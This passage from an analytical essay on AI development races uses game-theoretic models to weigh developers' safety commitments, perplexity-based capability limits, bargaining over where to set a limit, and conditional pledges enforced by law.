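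Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as the best such models improved overall, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same holds for the leading companies, even perfect compliance would slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov doubts that the figure would apply directly to them, especially if a limit left reinforcement learning as one of the few ways to improve. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers moving at 52 per cent of full speed would stay within the safety level only if safety research advanced at least as fast.

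In the two-action game, then, a developer could hold on pretraining and race on everything else. Its rivals would benefit less than if it held on everything, which lowers θ for all of them.

The two companies' scores also can't be compared directly. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's explanation that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Part of the problem, as Davidmanheim points out, is that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total surprise, −ln(probability), of 900. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second falls inside Pachocki's range.

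Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion if everyone used the same passage. OpenAI employees replied to Davidmanheim that the adjustment isn't hard and that Pachocki had made no specific proposal. Other doubts are harder to resolve. OpenAI acknowledges that it tested its models on only a small amount of text they had not seen in training, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that OpenAI's measurement method may partly explain the shape of its curve.

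### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers had already made their own commitments before these proposals, and some of those commitments depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous abilities into High and Critical levels. A model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it can do the work of a superhuman research scientist or speed up progress fivefold for several months. OpenAI would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

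Under the framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in an area if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a model with High or Critical abilities in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 100, OpenAI requires 80, and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 30. The clause would let OpenAI lower its requirement to any score above 30. If every developer had the same clause and kept to it, none could be the first to lower its standards, because each may only respond to a developer with weaker safeguards. But one outsider at 30 could allow all of them to lower their standards. The condition about overall risk might stop them, though each could argue that its own change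 adds little to the risk the outsider has already created.

This text may not stay in force for long. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which Constantin dates to 2023. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The announcement still linked to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which introduced the version with this clause.

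In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, moving from an unconditional promise towards a conditional position. Critics cited this decision in the statement described in The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). A believable promise to stop alone puts a developer in the upper dominance region, where it can start a chain. In the earlier group of five laboratories with priors of 1.1, 0.8, 0.55, 0.3 and 0.1, all five had to hold. If the first prior fell to 0.9, either all five could hold or all five could race. One developer's decision can therefore make a race possible even if no other developer changes its mind.

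Anthropic's decision to drop its promise changed little if its rivals had never expected the company to keep it.

### The proposals as moves in the game

The table gives the main effect that each step would have in the models, if developers believed it and carried it out.

| Step | Main effect in the game |
|---|---|
| Employees' statement and Amodei's essays | Reveal something about priors |
| Published perplexity scores | Add public evidence about capability |
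| Outside evaluators | Make departures from a limit visible sooner |
| White House accord | Adds some costs and some outside checking |
| OpenAI's pause in August | Holds for a short time without waiting for rivals |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals | Makes restraint depend on what others do |
| Anthropic's decision in February | Removes a promise to hold alone |

Amodei's first essay reveals more about his position than his 25 per cent estimate did, because it addresses what restraint could achieve as well as the size of the danger. He writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The employees' statement contains no estimates and reveals less about their position.

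The published scores are better evidence of speed than of danger. Public evidence can bring developers' estimates of θ closer together and so make several outcomes possible again. The effect is probably small here, because developers who see the same curve still disagree about what it means for safety.

The curves may matter more for detecting a race. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, Anthropic's charts include then-unreleased internal models from August, September and November. Seeing a rival's progress sooner makes pacing easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it can make close rivals less careful in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Pachocki accepts that publishing gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. Rivals can judge from the curves how fast a company is improving, but not how far ahead it is, because the heights of the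 curves aren't comparable across companies.

The use of outside evaluators also spread. Anthropic committed to it on its own in September, and OpenAI began its programme in November. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's example, but the Hugging Face incident could have persuaded both companies separately, and the accord, which came between the two, could also have influenced OpenAI.

A commitment to outside evaluators also restricts a company much less than a commitment to stop. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how each company divides its computing power. A company can report all of this without slowing its AI development.

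OpenAI's pause in August comes closest to a case of a developer holding to a limit alone. But losing two weeks of training is a much smaller sacrifice than keeping a standing limit, and OpenAI was responding to a danger it had measured itself in its own model, Astra. The pause is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would keep to a limit for a year while its rivals ignored it. Altman and Brockman did say that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Taken literally, this describes a dominance region, but a developer that mainly wanted its rivals to slow down would say the same thing.

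None of these steps directly raises the cost of racing for a developer that refuses to take part, and some raise the cost of caution. OpenAI's new monitoring, which Constantin reports is mandatory for its most capable training runs, uses about 20 per cent more computing power. This adds to C, the cost of holding even if everyone else holds, in the formula that turns a risk estimate into a position in the game. If the extra cost of facing only racing rivals is $100 billion, each $10 billion added to C lowers a developer's μ by 0.1.

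### Choosing the number

In the game of Hold and Race, the safety limit is given. In 2026 the developers were still discussing how to measure a limit and where to set it, and more disagreement affects that discussion differently from how it affects the game.

In a hypothetical case, three developers can already compare scores, and each has a preferred limit on log-perplexity. The more worried a developer is, the higher the limit it prefers. An agreement at its preferred limit is worth 3 to it, in arbitrary units, and every 0.01 away from that limit takes off 1. No agreement is worth 0, so each developer accepts limits up to 0.03 from its preferred one. A more worried developer refuses a limit looser than that because it would add too little safety for the burden of complying, and a less worried one refuses a limit stricter than that because it would have to give up too much.

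| Preferred limits | Limits all three accept | Limits they would argue over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72, 0.72, 0.72 | 0.69 to 0.75 | None, since all prefer 0.72 |
| 0.73, 0.72, 0.71 | 0.70 to 0.74 | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| 0.74, 0.72, 0.70 | 0.71 to 0.73 | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| 0.75, 0.72, 0.69 | 0.72 only | None, since only 0.72 is acceptable |
| 0.76, 0.72, 0.68 | None | No agreement |

The width of the acceptable range is 0.06 minus the gap between the highest and lowest preferred limits, so the middle developer's preference does not affect it.

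As disagreement grows, the developers first come to want different limits and then have no range left to bargain over. In the third row, a limit of 0.73 gives the three developers gains of 2, 2 and 0, while 0.71 gives them 0, 2 and 2. All three gain from having some limit in that range, but the two at the ends want different ones, so they have to bargain. In the fourth row, the limit is pinned down to a single number, but the developers at both ends gain nothing from it, so the smallest change in either one's views would end the agreement.

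Bargaining also gives developers a reason to hide what they would accept. In the third row, the most worried developer might insist that it can't go below 0.73, and the least worried that it can't go above 0.71. If both are bluffing and neither gives way, the developers miss an agreement they all would have accepted.

Measurement uncertainty narrows the acceptable range further. Suppose a score could be off by 0.01 in either direction after conversion to a common scale. The most worried developer then asks for a limit of 0.72, to be sure the true limit is at least 0.71. The least worried won't go above 0.72, because it wants to be sure the true limit is at most 0.73. The acceptable range, which ran from 0.71 to 0.73, now contains only 0.72.

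A real developer's preferred limit would also reflect its place in the market. OpenAI already has models below 0.8, so a limit slightly below its current position would stop it soon, while a company further behind could keep advancing until it caught up. An outsider who heard two companies argue for different limits couldn't tell how much of the difference came from their views of the danger.

### Ways to settle on a number

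People who can't agree on the merits sometimes settle on an option that stands out, which Schelling called a focal point. The obvious candidate is 0.70, a round number at the edge of the only range Pachocki named. All three developers would accept it in the second row of the table, although the most worried one would gain nothing. In the third row, that developer would lose 1 and refuse. The first published number also has an advantage over later ones. Davidmanheim complains that a proposal in terms of perplexity per token leaves other developers to explain why a fair rule would need an adjustment.

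An obvious limit can also be one that no longer restrains anyone. For limits on computing power, 10²⁶ operations is a natural choice because California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses it to define a frontier model. But 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations to train, often far fewer, so a limit at 10²⁶ would not have prevented their training.

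Pachocki proposes a limit that moves with evidence. Developers can all accept such a limit because they disagree about how likely it is to move. In the last row of the table, no fixed limit is acceptable. Suppose the developers instead set the limit at 0.74 and lower it to 0.70 if safety researchers reach an agreed milestone early. The most worried developer thinks this has a 20 per cent chance of happening, and the least worried thinks it has an 80 per cent chance. For simplicity, only the final limit counts. The most worried developer values 0.74 at 1 and 0.70 at −3, so it expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2. The least worried values them the other way round and also expects 0.2. The developer in the middle gets 1 in either case, so all three accept.

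The most and least worried developers each agree because they expect the evidence to favour their own side, and one of them will be disappointed. If researchers reach the milestone, the most worried developer is left with −3 and would rather leave the agreement or deny that the milestone has been met. A vague milestone would make this dispute more likely. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. He would rather limit computing power or, failing that, make developers wait before deploying new models.

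Conditional pledges address the fear of holding while others race. The five laboratories in the earlier example, with priors of 0.02, 0.05, 0.5, 0.95 and 0.98, could all hold or all race. If they sign a pledge that takes effect only when all five have signed, none risks anything by signing, and each gains at least 0.02 if it takes effect. Such a pledge removes the main reason to expect a race, provided that every laboratory can check that the others are keeping it.

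The same pledge fails in the group with priors of −0.1, 0.2, 0.45, 0.7 and 0.9, because the first laboratory would lose 0.1 by holding even if all the others held too. The pledge can work if each laboratory also gets an extra 0.2 when all its rivals hold, whether or not it holds itself. The first laboratory then signs, because it gains 0.1 under the pledge, while refusing would leave all five racing and give it nothing. But once the other four are bound to hold, it would get 0.2 by racing and only 0.1 by holding, so the pledge has to be enforceable.

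A government can provide that enforcement by law, and it can also set the limit without every developer's consent. If it set the limit at 0.72 in the last row of the table, the developers at both ends would each be 1 worse off than with no agreement. A penalty slightly above 1 for breaking the limit would be enough to make them comply. The argument over the number would then move to the legislature, which the same developers could lobby.

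Amodei expects some useful forms of coordination between companies to face legal obstacles and need government support, so law may be necessary even for limits that every American developer would accept. But a national law can't bind foreign developers, and Sutskever's condition and Amodei's third step both concern those developers. The White House accord relies on voluntary commitments and leaves foreign developers free to race.
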